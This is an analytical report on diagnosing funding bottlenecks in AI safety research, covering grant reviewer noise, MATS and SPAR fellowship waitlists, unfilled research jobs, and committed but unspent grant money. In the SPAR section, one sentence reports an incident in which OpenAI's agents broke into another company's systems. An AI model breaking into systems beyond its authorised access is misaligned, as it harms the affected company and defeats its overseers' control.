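Open Philanthropy ran the call partly as an experiment to measure demand for funding, and asked people to send a short expression of interest even if they were unsure they would accept a grant. Counts of applications and awards by topic would be very useful, but Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published them. Individual awards are public. Good Ventures lists a $1.1 million grant to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for collaborations with outside researchers related to the call, but does not say which of the 21 areas the grant belongs to.

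Even full counts would need careful interpretation. Open Philanthropy advised applicants who could choose between topics to avoid the high-bar areas, which would reduce applications there however many good ideas there were. It also kept the form open for three months after the April deadline, mainly for applicants it had asked to revise and resubmit (*Request for Proposals*, 2025). Anyone else who applied in that period faced a high bar. A record of only acceptances and refusals would not distinguish weak ideas from late ones or ones that needed another draft.

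### How well reviewers can rank close cases

The ranked list is only as reliable as the reviewers' scores. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health, giving 25 real cancer research applications to 43 experienced reviewers. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications.

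All 25 applications had won funding, 16 on the first try and nine after revision. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers may be unable to rank good proposals, which is what a funder has to do near her bar. It doesn't show that they fail to recognise bad ones.

A steep drop in value at the funding bar is easier to trust than a shallow one, because reviewer error is less likely to reverse the order of the applications on either side. Suppose each reviewer's score differs from the true value by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4. In the monitoring list, the applications just above and below the bar are at 1.1 and 0.8. If those are their true values, one reviewer scoring both will put them in the wrong order about 30% of the time. Averaging three independent reviewers cuts this to about 18%. In the theory list, where the two applications are at 1.3 and 0.5, a single reviewer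 gets the order wrong only about 8% of the time.

Reviewer errors also make marginal applications look better than they are in directions where most applications are poor, because more of the high scores there are overestimates. Suppose true values in a direction average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and one reviewer, whose errors also have a standard deviation of 0.4, scores a proposal at 1.1. If true values and errors both follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the proposal's true value is only 0.8. The funder should get a second opinion before adding this proposal to the fundable but unfunded sum.

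Reviewers may also share an error, which averaging won't remove. The Long-Term Future Fund described a typical borderline case in which a fairly prominent safety researcher is excited about a junior colleague's project, but the fund's managers and some of its advisers are not. The prominent researcher knows the subject better but has a stake in the project, and the managers may all be applying the same general view of what is worth doing. The funder would learn more from a specialist with no connection to the applicant than from another manager at the same fund.

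The other way to test a cut-off is to compare what happened to applicants just above and just below it. These applicants are very similar, so later differences should mostly be due to the money. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examines applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

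This result could mean that the marginal grants were worth little or, as Jacob and Lefgren suggest, that researchers who missed an NIH grant found money elsewhere and did much of the same work. Alignment researchers have fewer alternative funders, but a refused applicant can still take a job at an AI company or continue part-time. A year after a refusal, the funder should ask what each applicant did instead. If three of the four refused monitoring projects went ahead anyway, the refusals left $200,000 of work undone, not $800,000. Publication counts would be a poor measure of this in theoretical research, where one good theorem may take several years.

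### Missing, misjudged and duplicated applications

Even a funder that scores every application accurately can misjudge a topic if good proposals were never submitted. People do not spend weeks on a proposal they expect a funder to refuse, so a topic with a high bar will have few applications, and its funder may conclude that there is little to fund. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving has had no good applications for many of the gaps it considers critical, so it now looks for founders itself.

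In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) describes how much an application can depend on the funder. A researcher asked him for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something larger, and after several conversations gave him and a colleague $1 million to start a project on formal software verification (mathematical proof that a program does what it should). They later founded a company, and told Mendel they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. A ranked list made before those conversations would have put the unfunded sum at $10,000.

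Mendel also reports that his team tripled in size in a year and roughly tripled its grants, while the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same. If so, grant quality across technical AI safety was not falling steeply at that level of spending. But he made this claim while recruiting colleagues, and it was too early to know what most of the new grants would achieve.

Favaloro, another grantmaker there who works on the same kind of grants, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back spending, but recalled that when the organisation looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Both accounts can be true if many good projects don't take shape until someone helps a researcher plan them. A funder who sees no projects to fund should therefore invite one-page outlines from people who could do the work before concluding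 that there are none.

The evaluator's background can distort the scores. A colleague of Mendel's, commenting on his article, thought that without him the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in interpretability and theory. Mendel knew those areas, so he attracted better proposals, assessed them faster and was more willing to defend them. The colleague suspected that other areas of similar size still lacked an evaluator like him. An outsider comparing grants from before and after Mendel's arrival might have thought that interpretability and theory had improved, when the change was partly due to having him read the proposals.

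Evaluators can partly correct for this by scoring the researcher separately from the research. Oliver Habryka, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, explained in the report by Bergal and colleagues why he recommended $220,000 for Alexander Turner's alignment research even though he strongly disagreed with much of its direction. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka had expected from that approach, and Habryka thought it especially important to support work that showed he was at least partly wrong. He also recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's theoretical work, although he had studied its core relatively little and had found nobody who could explain it simply. He relied on references and on her contributions to other discussions. References can be wrong, and a small circle of theorists may all recommend one another. But a funder who accepted only proposals her own staff could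 follow would risk rejecting most of the work in a mathematical direction.

Different funders also reject some of the same projects. If four funders reject the same $200,000 proposal, adding up their lists gives $800,000 of unfunded work instead of $200,000. The funder should match applications by person and project, and remove any that have since been funded. The Long-Term Future Fund sent almost all the outstanding applications it had permission to share to Lightcone Commons, where funders who like the same project can split the cost. A shared list makes duplicates easier to spot and gives the funder one pool to rank.

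A grantmaker should be careful about what she infers from another funder's refusal. Projects that remain unfunded after several rounds are more likely to have problems that don't show in the proposal, such as a difficult collaborator or an earlier grant that produced nothing. But some funders assume a project is flawed if a specialist fund has rejected it, so one mistaken judgement can lead to several refusals. The applicant can usually say which funders refused and whether they gave a reason. If a funder had no money left that round, the project's score shouldn't change. If nobody there could assess the proposal, the grantmaker has a reason to find someone who can.

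## Reading waitlists for mentors and for places

Many people try to enter a research direction through a fellowship before they can write a proposal of their own, and the fellowships turn most of them away. Those rejections don't prove that talented people are being left out for lack of money, because a fellowship also rejects people when it has no mentors left.

She can often tell the two cases apart by looking separately at the queue of applicants waiting for a mentor and the queue of mentors waiting for a programme to give them fellows.

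### The four combinations

| | Mentors waiting | No mentors waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good applicants waiting | Money or places are scarce | Supervision is scarce |
| No good applicants waiting | Entrants are scarce | Interest is low, or nobody records the queue |

If ten good applicants want to join the theory direction and none of its three seniors has time for another junior, the direction is capacity-limited. But if two of the seniors have each asked a fellowship programme for two fellows and it has refused, supervision is available and the programme lacks the money, staff or desks to use it. That is evidence of misallocation, provided the fellows' work would clear the funding bar.

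Sometimes mentors have free hours but receive few applications, or only weak ones. The funder could then pay for introductory courses or for recruiting mathematicians from other fields.

A direction with no waitlist for either mentors or places is the hardest case to interpret. Few people may be interested in it. But if no programme offers a place in it, interested people may instead email the one theorist whose papers they know, and nobody counts those emails. The funder can ask each senior researcher how many of the people who wrote to them last year they would have liked to supervise.

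Waiting applicants also have to match the waiting mentors. SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, warns applicants that a mentor may decline a brilliant person whose strengths lie elsewhere. If ten good programmers are waiting but all four available mentors want mathematicians, more money won't add any fellowships. So the funder should count pairs, by asking each waiting mentor which of the waiting applicants they would take now if there were funding, and counting each applicant only once. If six applicants and four free mentor slots yield two such pairs, the direction can use two more fellowships this round.

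### How MATS chooses its mentors

The MATS fellowship reports that 87 prospective mentors applied to its winter 2024–25 programme. It asked each how many fellows they expected to take on average, and the answers added up to 223. MATS could support about 80 fellows, so mentors wanted nearly three for every place.

Some of those 87 people may not have been good supervisors, and MATS relied on outside advisers to judge. It listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and used the 12 who were available. They came from safety non-profits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think-tanks and grantmakers. Most focused on applicants in their own fields. All but one application had at least three reviewers, and the median was four.

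MATS generally accepted mentors with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied, partly because it suspected that its advisers were biased. It paid special attention to advisers who specialised in neglected areas when considering mentors in those areas. The advisers also recommended how many fellows each mentor should get. A commenter complained that nobody could judge the advisers from MATS's general descriptions of them, and asked MATS to name them.

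MATS set the cut-offs at 5 and 7 partly to reach 80 fellows, so it may have turned down a mentor rated 6.5 because of the programme's size. To find out how much usable supervision went unused, a funder would need to know how many mentors rated between 5 and 7 were refused and how many fellows they asked for. The total of 223 is too high for this purpose because it includes mentors whom the advisers rated poorly.

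Interpretability researchers made up a smaller share of the accepted mentors than of the applicants, while researchers in evaluations and in oversight and control made up a larger one. MATS did not say why, but the most likely reason is that it deliberately changed its portfolio. In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS had announced the advisory board and a shift away from "such a large interpretability dominance". Lower ratings for interpretability applicants could also have produced this result, and we would need average scores by track to know.

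If MATS was rebalancing, some of the interpretability mentors it refused may be good supervisors whom another programme could use immediately, but if the advisers rated them poorly, another programme may gain little by taking them on. Counting mentors exaggerates the change a little, because a larger share of fellows than of mentors in that cohort worked on interpretability.

### Acceptance rates on both sides

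Kidd (2025), one of MATS's two executive directors, gives acceptance rates over a longer period in *AI safety undervalues founders* and the discussion below it.

| | Summer 2022 | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prospective mentors | 100% | 27% (winter 2026) |
| Applicants | 33% | 4.3% (summer 2025) |

In 2022, MATS used every mentor who applied and still rejected two-thirds of applicants. If enough of those applicants were good, mentors were scarce. Kidd said in an older comment that mentors were scarce and that many of the people MATS rejected were very proficient. By 2025 MATS was also turning away most mentors, which suggests a shortage of money or places, so a funder still relying on the 2022 diagnosis could easily be wrong.

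The size of the summer 2026 programme fits the newer diagnosis. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. The mentors who applied in winter 2024–25 wanted about 2.6 each. If the 2026 mentors wanted as many, they could have taken over 130 more. This is a rough estimate, because several mentors often share one project and some give it only a little time.

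Acceptance rates can fall sharply without any change in standards. Kidd reports that mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, while the research talent that MATS deployed grew only 1.25-fold. If places also grew 1.25-fold, the acceptance rate would drop by about 43% a year for mentors and 31% for fellows, whether the new applicants were all as good as the earlier ones or all unsuitable.

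Kidd, who runs a training programme and acknowledges the conflict of interest, concludes that training programmes and founders are the main constraints on the field's growth. His figures show that MATS had become the bottleneck between two growing groups, but not how many people in either group were good enough. They also combine all of MATS's subjects.

### The summer 2026 applicants

*MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned web analysis of MATS data dated 10 May 2026, gives figures by subject for summer 2026. MATS does not seem to have publicly endorsed or disowned it. Someone at MATS, or working for it, probably produced it, because it draws on application records and mentor evaluations that an outsider would not normally have, and it recommends changes to the next round. *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* also credits a person called Sanyu with noticing a fault in the application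 form, and MATS lists Sanyu Rajakumar as the manager who runs its application process.

Some of the numbers can be checked against each other. The page on how the applicant pool has changed gives 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025. Kidd says that MATS accepted about 7% of the people who completed every stage, which would make 102 fellows. That fits his estimate that the cohort was about a third of SPAR's 300. Other parts of the analysis are careless. One page gives the number of applicants who reached the mentors as 804, but the page on matching gives it as 1,059. According to the text on the applicant pool, the share of people with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but the table above it shows a fall from 44% to 35%. The counts of people whom mentors ranked agree across pages, so those are safer to use.

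According to *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied to MATS. A language model screened out about a tenth of them, and a scoring system cut the rest to 804 whom mentors could consider. Mentors work in "streams", each with its own research agenda. The streams looked more closely at 519 people, usually with an interview or a work test, and ranked 189 as people they might take. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waitlist.

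The queue was 2,077 people long counting everyone without an offer, 678 counting only those who reached the mentors, and 393 counting only those a stream looked at more closely. Only 63 people were on a mentor's list but had no offer. That last number is the one to start from, because someone who would have to supervise those applicants had judged them.

The figure may be somewhat too low. The page on special routes to the mentors describes 14 people whom the main score had not selected but who got through on a coding test. Streams ranked five of them. The group is small, but the scoring system probably kept out others whom mentors would have wanted.

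In autumn 2026, MATS offered each fellow $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, or about $39,000 for a three-month programme. At that rate, places for all 63 people on the waitlist would cost around $2.5 million, plus housing, travel and staff. This is the most the waitlist could use in one round, assuming mentors could take everyone on it.

Comparing rates across years is harder because the result depends on who counts as an applicant. For summer 2025, the MATS rate was 4.3% of everyone who started an application, or 7% of people who completed all the stages. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants, so the fellowship seems to have become easier to enter by the first measure and harder by the second.

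### Does the theory track have a shortage?

Here are the same figures by track, with the share of ranked people who got no offer:

| Track | Ranked | Offered | Ranked but not offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empirical | 147 | 107 | 40 (27%) |
| Theory | 75 | 36 | 39 (52%) |
| Policy and strategy | 30 | 17 | 13 (43%) |
| Technical governance | 25 | 20 | 5 (20%) |
| Compute infrastructure | 14 | 6 | 8 (57%) |

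The 52% share for theory is nearly double the share for empirical work, and it comes from mentors' own rankings. A funder who already suspects that theory is short of money will notice it at once.

The track counts in this table overlap because they record the boxes applicants ticked at the start, and applicants could tick several. The ranked column adds up to 291, although streams ranked only 189 people. Someone who ticked both empirical and theory appears in both rows, even if only an interpretability stream ranked them.

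Of the 63 people on the waitlist, 40 had ticked empirical and 23 had not. So at most 23 of the 39 theory applicants on the waitlist were interested in theory but not in empirical work, and at least 16 had ticked both. It is possible that nobody ticked only theory, since the policy, governance and computing tracks have enough entries to account for all 23. The queue for theory mentors may therefore be much shorter than 39. Finding its real length would require counting waitlisted applicants by the stream that ranked them.

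The numbers are also small. The compute infrastructure share is 8 out of 14 people, which is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from a third to more than three-quarters. The difference between theory and empirical is hard to explain by ordinary sampling error, but a few mentors could have caused it, because each stream decides how long a list to submit. If one theory mentor ranked 15 people for two places, 13 of the 39 would come from that list, and without them the theory share would fall to 42%.

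Even a correct count for theory would not show whether places or mentors' time limited the number of fellows. Suppose a mentor ranks five people and gets two. She may have asked for five and been limited by the number of places, or she may have had time to supervise only two. The funder needs to know how many fellows the mentors in each theory stream asked for and how many they received.

Supervising theoretical research may also take more time per person. The Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group that took part in the summer 2026 programme, told applicants they would meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and that two or three hours was not uncommon. An agent foundations mentor offered each fellow an hour, plus a two-hour group meeting. A mentor with six free hours a week can take six fellows at one hour each, but only two at three hours each. The funder should therefore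 ask mentors how many hours they have free, as well as how many fellows they would like.

### What else makes a waitlist longer

A funder who adds up rejections across rounds or fellowships will count some people more than once. According to *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. Reapplying now takes less effort, because MATS lets people who applied earlier in 2026 reuse their answers.

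Repeat applicants are still worth looking at, because streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. They may have improved between applications, or only the stronger ones may have tried again. Either way, one person who applied twice to work on theory and reached a theory mentor's list both times is better evidence of a real queue than two people who each applied once.

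Applications could rise just because a program offers better terms or famous mentors. For winter 2027, MATS raised the stipend from $5,000 to $6,400 a month and the computing budget for technical fellows to as much as $16,000. It also advertises mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a famous mentor will have a long queue in almost any subject.

A mentor's waitlist may partly reflect prestige, so the funder can ask waitlisted applicants whether they would accept a less famous mentor in the same direction. Many might agree. Of the 108 people who had accepted summer 2026 offers, 40 got their first choice of stream and 24 took one they had ranked fourth or lower. But this sample excludes people who declined offers, who are the most likely to have cared about a particular mentor.

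A rising bar changes who is on the list. Kidd says that MATS has raised its standards with every programme for four years, in which case some people it refuses today are better than some it accepted in 2022. A critic in the same discussion thought that the typical fellow had become worse, because many could no longer explain why AI might be an existential risk. They were partly talking about different abilities. Kidd pointed to coding scores and mentors' ratings, and agreed that fellows spend more time on experiments and less on strategy than they used to. (The unsigned analysis finds mentors' ratings roughly flat over four cohorts.)

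A theory funder cannot learn from either view of the average fellow whether the theory applicants are good. She could mix a few anonymised applications from past theory fellows into the current waitlist and ask a mentor to rate them all. If the mentor's ratings do not set the past fellows apart, the people on the waitlist are probably good enough.

### SPAR's queue

SPAR is part-time and remote and, according to Kidd, pays no stipends, so each extra place costs relatively little. When good applicants are left waiting there, a shortage of mentors is therefore a more likely cause than it would be at MATS. SPAR says its mentors often have more strong applicants than openings.

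Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR, reports 6,000 applications in the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expects to accept well over 500 people, a little more than 8%. Many applicants mentioned recent news, including the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Kairos found that many more of the applications were weak and that strong ones increased less quickly, so the 2.5-fold rise overstates the growth in usable talent. Kairos has not said by how much, and does not seem to have published applications by research area.

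The supply of mentors has grown as well. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, about 50% more than in the previous round. It can expand faster than MATS partly because it accepts less experienced mentors, usually requiring at least about the level of a late-stage PhD student or a former MATS fellow. Kairos now plans to hire research managers to support newer mentors. If that works, money can buy some supervision within months, at least for projects that a relatively junior researcher can lead. Money may help less in a mathematical direction where only three people can tell whether a proof strategy is promising.

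SPAR's mentors do not have to take anyone if no applicant suits them. If a theory project attracts 80 applicants and its mentor still leaves the place empty, a lack of stipends or mentor time was not the problem in that case. The funder should ask the mentor what the applicants lacked.

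## Interpreting jobs that stay unfilled

Research groups may have jobs open for months even though newcomers finishing fellowships in the same direction need work. The groups may have found good candidates but lost them to employers who pay more, in which case they lack money. A funder who counts ten unfilled jobs in the theory direction could therefore be wrong to conclude that it lacks people and can't use more money.

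Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *Occupational Labor Shortages*, define a shortage as a lasting gap between the number of workers that employers want and the number willing to do the job at a particular wage. Anyone who claims that theory is short of researchers should therefore say at what pay. Some vacancies are normal. Köllő, Nagy and Tóth point out in *How to Define Labour Shortage* that employers and workers need time to find each other, and that there is no agreed point at which a slow search becomes a shortage.

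### What a group's hiring records can show

The funder can ask each group for records of its last few hiring rounds. In the table below, a qualified finalist is someone who reached the last stage and who the group thought could do the job.

| Why the job is unfilled | What to look for in the records |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody available has the skill | Few or no qualified finalists, even after the group raised pay or advertised more widely |
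| The pay is too low | Qualified finalists who refused offers and took similar jobs for more money |
| The bar is higher than the work needs | Finalists whom the group judged too weak, and who now do similar work well elsewhere |
| Managers cannot take on more people | Qualified finalists who got no offer, and a high number of staff per manager |
| The group advertises permanently | No budget or start date for the post, or several hires from one advertisement |

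The number of applicants is a poor guide, because a hundred people without the right mathematics can't fill a theory job. How long a job has been open also means little until the funder knows what happened in those months. If the advertisement is permanent, she should count from the day the group had both the money and a manager for the post. *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?* (Veneri, 1999) describes an American study from the 1960s that similarly counted only positions with budgeted funds.

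Employers often don't notice that their hiring standards have risen. Veneri explains that employers get used to a certain calibre of candidate when there are plenty to choose from, then report a shortage when candidates become scarcer, even though qualified people would still take the job. The funder could ask how many of a group's current staff would have met today's requirements when they joined. If only three of ten would have, and all ten do good work, the requirements are probably too strict.

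Low pay can be hard to see because an employer may fill its jobs anyway. *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers* (Folk, 1968) describes American school systems that had to pay mathematics teachers the same as all other teachers, so they could not compete for mathematicians, and untrained teachers taught many of the classes. Folk also warns that a company can pay less than the going rate for years and still hire much of the staff it needs, while its best engineers gradually leave. A research group with no vacancies could have the same problem, so the funder should also look at who left and where they went.

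Some groups don't advertise because they expect nobody suitable to apply. Köllő and colleagues report that more than 80% of Hungarian industrial companies complained of a labour shortage, while barely 2% of jobs were vacant. They think many firms had given up creating jobs. But they note that complaints often come from firms that pay below the market rate. They also cite a study of Russian industry in which the firms that complained were less efficient than average and did not respond by raising pay or training more people. A theory group that blames a lack of talent should be able to show what it has tried.

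### Dynamic shortages

In the 1950s, American employers complained that they could not find enough engineers and scientists. The economists Blank and Stigler found that engineers' pay had mostly fallen relative to other workers' pay since 1929, and concluded that there was no shortage. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, replied that the complaints had begun only after the Korean War, when engineers' relative pay started to rise. They argued that vacancies can last for years while pay is rising, and called this a dynamic shortage.

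Jobs stay unfilled when demand for workers keeps growing faster than pay adjusts. An employer needs time to notice that it can't hire at its current salary and to approve a higher one. Workers then need time to hear about the better offer and move. By the time pay reaches the level that would have filled last year's vacancies, employers want more people again.

A companion paper, Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, works out the mathematics. With a single job market and steadily growing demand, the number of unfilled jobs settles at:

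unfilled jobs = growth in demand ÷ (speed of pay response × effect of pay)

Growth in demand is the number of jobs employers would add each year if pay stayed the same. The speed of pay response is how much employers raise annual salaries each year for every unfilled job. The effect of pay is the number of unfilled jobs that each extra dollar of salary removes, either by attracting candidates or by making employers want fewer staff.

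Suppose employers in a research direction want three more researchers every year. Raising salaries by $10,000 attracts two more candidates and leads employers to drop one post, so it removes three vacancies. Employers raise salaries by $1,000 a year for each vacancy. Vacancies then increase until there are ten and stay at that level, because salaries are now rising by $10,000 a year, which removes the three vacancies that growing demand adds each year.

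In this example, salaries stay about $33,000 below the level that would leave no vacancies. If employers reacted twice as fast, there would be only five vacancies, although salaries would still rise by $10,000 a year. An immediate rise of $33,000 would clear all ten vacancies, because employers would fill about seven and drop the other three. But vacancies would soon build up again if demand kept growing and employers went back to reacting slowly.

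If a shortage is dynamic, pay should have been rising, and a further rise should fill jobs. If salaries in the theory direction have been flat for three years despite ten vacancies, the groups may be unable to raise them. Köllő and colleagues note that the speed of adjustment depends partly on how many people are on long-term contracts. Grants can have a similar effect, because a group that wrote its salaries into a two-year budget may have to wait for the next grant to raise them.

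The model also depends on people responding to pay, and that response can take a long time. Bound and Morales (2018), in *Workforce Trends in Computer Science*, note that the supply of scientists and engineers probably responds little in the short run, because growth requires more people to complete degrees. A single direction can grow faster by attracting people from neighbouring ones. In Arrow's model of several linked markets, higher pay in one draws workers away from the others, so raising pay for theorists might leave fewer researchers in interpretability.

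Averages across fields can hide shortages in some of them. Using later data, Folk found that engineers had been in short supply from 1953 onwards, but mostly in aeronautical and electrical engineering. Chemical, civil and mining engineers were relatively plentiful. The funder should likewise look at pay and vacancies in theoretical research separately from those in alignment research as a whole.

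### A 30% pay rise in two directions

Suppose the monitoring and theory directions each have 15 researchers and ten unfilled jobs. Every researcher earns $150,000 and needs another $50,000 for computing and overheads. Groups in both directions raise salaries by 30%, to $195,000. After six months, they have filled eight of the ten jobs in monitoring but only one in theory.

If the jobs are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. They may not be independent, since one theory group with a difficult director could account for six of the ten vacancies in its research direction.

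Raising pay to fill jobs can cost more than the new salaries because, as Veneri points out, employers who offer more to new staff may have to raise everyone else's pay too. For 15 existing researchers, those rises come to $675,000 a year. The eight new monitoring researchers cost $1.96 million, so the total is about $2.6 million. If each new researcher produces work worth 400,000 units a year, the money yields 1.2 units per dollar, which is above the funding bar of 1.0. Hiring only one equally productive researcher would cost $920,000 including the same rises, and would yield only 0.43 units per dollar.

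Before calling monitoring misallocated, the funder should find out where the eight people came from. If three of them left other monitoring groups that can't replace them, the direction has gained only five researchers. Even after subtracting the $735,000 those groups save, the yield falls to about 1.05, barely above the bar. If four had left such groups, it would be about 0.97, just below the bar.

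Judging by the theory result, low pay probably doesn't explain most of the vacancies, at least up to $195,000, but the result doesn't show what does. If the nine remaining jobs attracted a dozen qualified finalists, the groups probably lack managers. If they attracted none, the skill may be rare or the hiring bar too high. Good candidates may also have stayed away because they doubt that the direction's questions are worth answering, in which case the direction could be low-merit. Six months is also too short for anyone to have trained for the work in response to the higher salary.

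### How official assessments combine the measures

Governments that let employers recruit abroad for shortage occupations have to decide which occupations qualify. In Britain, the Migration Advisory Committee began reviewing a list of them in 2008. Its early method used twelve indicators, each with a threshold. Under the 2019 version, an occupation had to be skilled enough, in shortage, and one where migration was a sensible remedy (Welsh Government, 2020). The committee ranked the skilled occupations on its shortage indicators, and each occupation needed data on at least five of them. The committee also published data for employers to check, including real pay and vacancies in each occupation (Migration Advisory Committee, 2023).

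A funder could usefully separate the question of whether there is a shortage from the question of how to fix it. If the theory direction is short of researchers, she still has to decide whether research grants, higher salaries or training would help.

Combining several measures does not make the answer automatic. Veneri tested 68 American occupations over 1992–97 against three conditions:

- employment grew at least 50% faster than average
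- pay grew at least 30% faster than average
- unemployment was at least 30% below average

Seven occupations met all three criteria. One was special education teaching, where employment grew by 43.8% and other research had found a severe shortage. For the other six, including airline pilots and mechanical engineers, Veneri found little or no supporting evidence of a tight market. The committee's chairman wrote in 2017 that it had never used its indicators mechanically to decide whether an occupation was in shortage.

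Each measure also misses some kinds of shortage. IFP, an American think tank that has proposed an index of ten indicators, notes that rising employment can reveal a shortage caused by growing demand but not one caused by a shrinking supply of workers. The proposed index leaves out employers' testimony, which IFP considers unreliable.

Official statistics are far too coarse for a direction with 15 researchers, but the funder can collect typical pay, the number of researchers, and the number of unfilled funded jobs for each of the last three years. If all three are rising, demand is probably rising faster than pay. If pay is rising and vacancies persist but the number of researchers hasn't changed, she should check for a shortage of skilled people or managers. If pay is flat and finalists keep refusing offers, higher salaries are worth trying first.

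### Coefficient Giving's unfilled jobs

The May 2026 post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* said that Coefficient Giving routinely closed hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned, and that it had extended the deadline for its current round to May 24 because too few people had applied. A commenter later posted what they said was the rejection email for the same jobs, which gave the number of applicants as more than 1,500.

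The two statements can both be true. The email's total may include people who applied after the extension, and it covered jobs in biosecurity as well as AI. Coefficient Giving may also have had many applications but few good ones. Another commenter suspected that it had extended the deadline to make its acceptance rate look more impressive, but offered no evidence.

Part of the dispute was about how much experience applicants needed. A commenter recalled that a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving had earlier asked for relatively senior people, perhaps with six or more years of work experience. He thought that if this was the requirement, the advertisement should state it instead of encouraging thousands of unsuitable people to apply. The post's author replied that some roles needed several years' experience but that generalist jobs often suited new graduates. He named four colleagues hired early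 in their careers who had quickly directed a lot of money. However, Coefficient Giving could take on only so many junior people before it needed more experienced managers.

Another commenter asked why the organization didn't make an offer to the runner-up. The author said it sometimes did, but would not hire anyone below a high bar for "fit for the role", partly because managers' time was scarce. Critics answered that it should hire more managers, or accept slightly weaker grantmakers rather than leave millions of dollars unspent. One argued that an employer with even one qualified candidate could not claim to lack talent.

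That last argument goes too far. A candidate who could do the job may still take up management time that would be better used elsewhere, and a grantmaker with poor judgement could fund harmful projects. But an employer that turns down capable people because it has too few managers won't fix that by attracting more applicants. The critics also have a point about the hiring bar. If a new grantmaker moves $30 million in the first year, as the author expects, someone half as productive would still move $15 million. Coefficient Giving would need to value its managers' time very highly, or worry a good deal about bad grants, to prefer leaving the job unfilled. Nobody in the discussion gave the number of qualified finalists, refused offers or staff per manager, which would have done much to settle the question.

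Managers' limited time also constrains hiring in alignment research, probably more severely, since so few people can supervise a new theorist. Fit is also hard to judge in a short hiring process, although research groups can look at a candidate's papers or set a trial problem.

Many new graduates would lack the background for a mathematical direction, so Coefficient Giving's success with them is less relevant there. Rejected researchers can also often do similar work at another group or an AI company, while few other employers would give a rejected grantmaker large sums to allocate. The replies did not discuss pay, but a theory group competing with AI companies for mathematicians has to consider it. The funder therefore needs hiring records from the research groups.

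## Tracing money that was committed but not spent

When a research group leaves a job open for a year, the salary stays in the group's account or its funder's. A large balance can mean that a direction has nothing good to spend money on. It can also build up because a foundation has set money aside for researchers who need it but has nobody free to read their proposals. To tell these cases apart, the funder needs to know which step kept the money from being spent.

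### From pledge to spending

A donor or company first pledges a sum, sometimes only in a public statement. Someone then assigns part of it to a research direction, for example by giving a grantmaker a budget for theory. The grantmaker investigates a proposal, and the foundation signs a grant agreement and pays the money out, often in instalments. The grantee then spends it on salaries and computing.

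| Where the money waits | Possible causes | What to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pledged, not assigned | The pledge has no schedule, or the donor has changed plans | Who can release the money, and by what date |
| Assigned, not granted | Too few grantmakers, or too few good proposals | How many proposals are waiting, for how long, and how good they are |
| Granted, not paid out | The grantee has not met a condition, or the foundation's checks are slow | Which side has to act next |
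| Paid out, not spent | The grantee cannot hire, or is saving for a later year | Its spending so far, compared with its plan |

Money that a foundation has assigned but not granted is the hardest to interpret. If many good proposals are waiting, the bottleneck is probably at the foundation. If no proposals are waiting, the direction may lack people with sound plans, or nobody at the foundation may have had time to look for them.

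Three measures help to locate the problem. The first compares payments with signed grants:

payout ratio = money paid out ÷ money committed

A three-year grant that pays evenly will have paid out about one-third of its total after a year, even if everything is going well. It is better to compare the amount paid with the amount due by that date. The funder should also check what "committed" covers, because some organisations use the word for pledges too.

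The age of a balance is the time since the money reached its present stage. The average age can be misleading. If $4 million reached that stage two months ago and $1 million reached it 22 months ago, the average is only six months, but there is probably a problem with the older million.

For money that a grantee already holds, the usual measure is:

months of reserves = unspent money ÷ average monthly spending

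An institute with $3 million that spends $250,000 a month has 12 months of reserves. If it has promised $1 million of that to doctoral students in later years, the remaining $2 million covers only eight months. Some reserve is sensible, since few people will leave a secure job for a group that could run out of money within months. The Long-Term Future Fund, with about a month of reserves in July 2023, had to put good grants on hold.

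### Two directions with $5 million unspent

Suppose that 18 months ago a foundation set aside $8 million for theory and $8 million for monitoring, to last two years. Here is where the money has got to:

| | Theory | Monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned | $8 million | $8 million |
| Granted | $8 million | $3 million |
| Paid out | $8 million | $3 million |
| Spent | $3 million | $3 million |

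Each direction has $5 million unspent, and the payout ratio is 100% in both. The theory money is held by an institute that planned to hire ten researchers and found two. The institute spends an average of about $167,000 a month, so it has 30 months of reserves, although its grant ends in six months. The monitoring groups have no reserves. Their $5 million is still at the foundation, where twelve proposals have waited an average of seven months for the one grantmaker who covers the subject.

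If the funder gave her own $3 million to the theory institute, its reserves would grow from 30 months to 48, but it would still have only two new researchers. She should check its hiring records to find out why it could not recruit more. If finalists turned down offers because of the salary, the institute may already have enough money to pay more and only need the foundation's permission to change its budget.

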